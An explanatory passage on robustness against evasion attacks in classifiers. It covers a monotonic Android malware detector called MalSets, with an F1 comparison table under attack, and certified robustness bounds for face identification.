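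Herzog and colleagues found a design for Android apps with fewer drawbacks. Their detector, MalSets, converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position across all the features. Adding a feature can raise these values but never lower them. The last step adds the values up with weights that are never negative, so the score is monotonic. The part that processes the text has no such restriction. It can also process features that weren't in the training data, which matters because 85 per cent of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

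They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 later months, with new labels for 400 apps each month. The table gives F1, which combines the share of malicious apps found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 100 for a perfect detector. For the last column, attackers altered every malicious app with the strongest of five attacks until it evaded detection or they reached their limit. Some of the altered apps were among those labelled.

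| Detector | F1 without attacks | F1 with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotonic last step | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector without attacks | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Monotonic decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| DREBIN, a linear detector | 30.5 | 0.0 |

The monotonic step lowers MalSets' F1 by about 20 per cent, compared with 23 to 65 per cent for three monotonic detectors based on older designs. One reason is that some harmless apps have every suspicious feature of a malicious app, so a monotonic detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. This seems to affect 32 per cent of malicious apps when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3 per cent when it reads every feature.

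When defenders retrain every month, MalSets has only a small advantage under attack, scoring 38.4 against 36.7 for the unrestricted version. The advantage grew to about 8 points when the attackers also avoided having their apps selected for labelling. Without attacks, the unrestricted version is clearly better. The choice therefore depends on how many malware authors adapt to the detector, and defenders who don't know this can run both, as Microsoft does.

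No attack hid an app that MalSets had detected, but the detector still missed many unaltered malicious apps. Its guarantee covers only added content and doesn't cover tampering with the training data. Herzog and colleagues leave open whether attackers can remove malicious features without breaking the malware.

### Two classes or thousands of people

A malware detector with two classes has only one possible wrong answer for each file. For a malicious file, "never classified as harmless" therefore means the same as ordinary local robustness. Across all files, the targeted requirement is easier to meet because it doesn't apply to harmless ones. Monotonic classifiers build this one-sided guarantee into the whole detector.

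In face identification, no single direction of error is safe. A company with 5,000 employees has 24,995,000 ordered pairs in which one employee could pass as another. If only ten employees can open the vault, the designer can forbid the 49,900 pairs in which one of the other 4,990 passes as one of those ten. Each of the ten still needs a separate robustness result, because an attacker will choose whoever is easiest to impersonate.

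The designer can often check many identities with one calculation. Suppose that the system accepts a match at a distance of 1.0 or less, and a verifier proves that no permitted change moves a picture's list of numbers by more than 0.2. If the distance obeys the usual rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then

distance from the changed picture to B ≥ distance from the original picture to B − 0.2

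The picture therefore can't match anyone whose stored picture was originally more than 1.2 away. For an enrolled person who is 1.1 away, the calculation is inconclusive, and the designer needs a separate query. The limit of 0.2 still applies when someone new enrols, so the designer only has to measure the new distances.

Strangers are harder to cover because the system never stored their pictures and the designer can't list everyone who might stand in front of the camera. A proof for a thousand test pictures of strangers covers only changes to those pictures. The designer can use the results to estimate how often the protection would hold for similar strangers, but an attacker who looks unusually like one of the ten may not be similar to the strangers tested.
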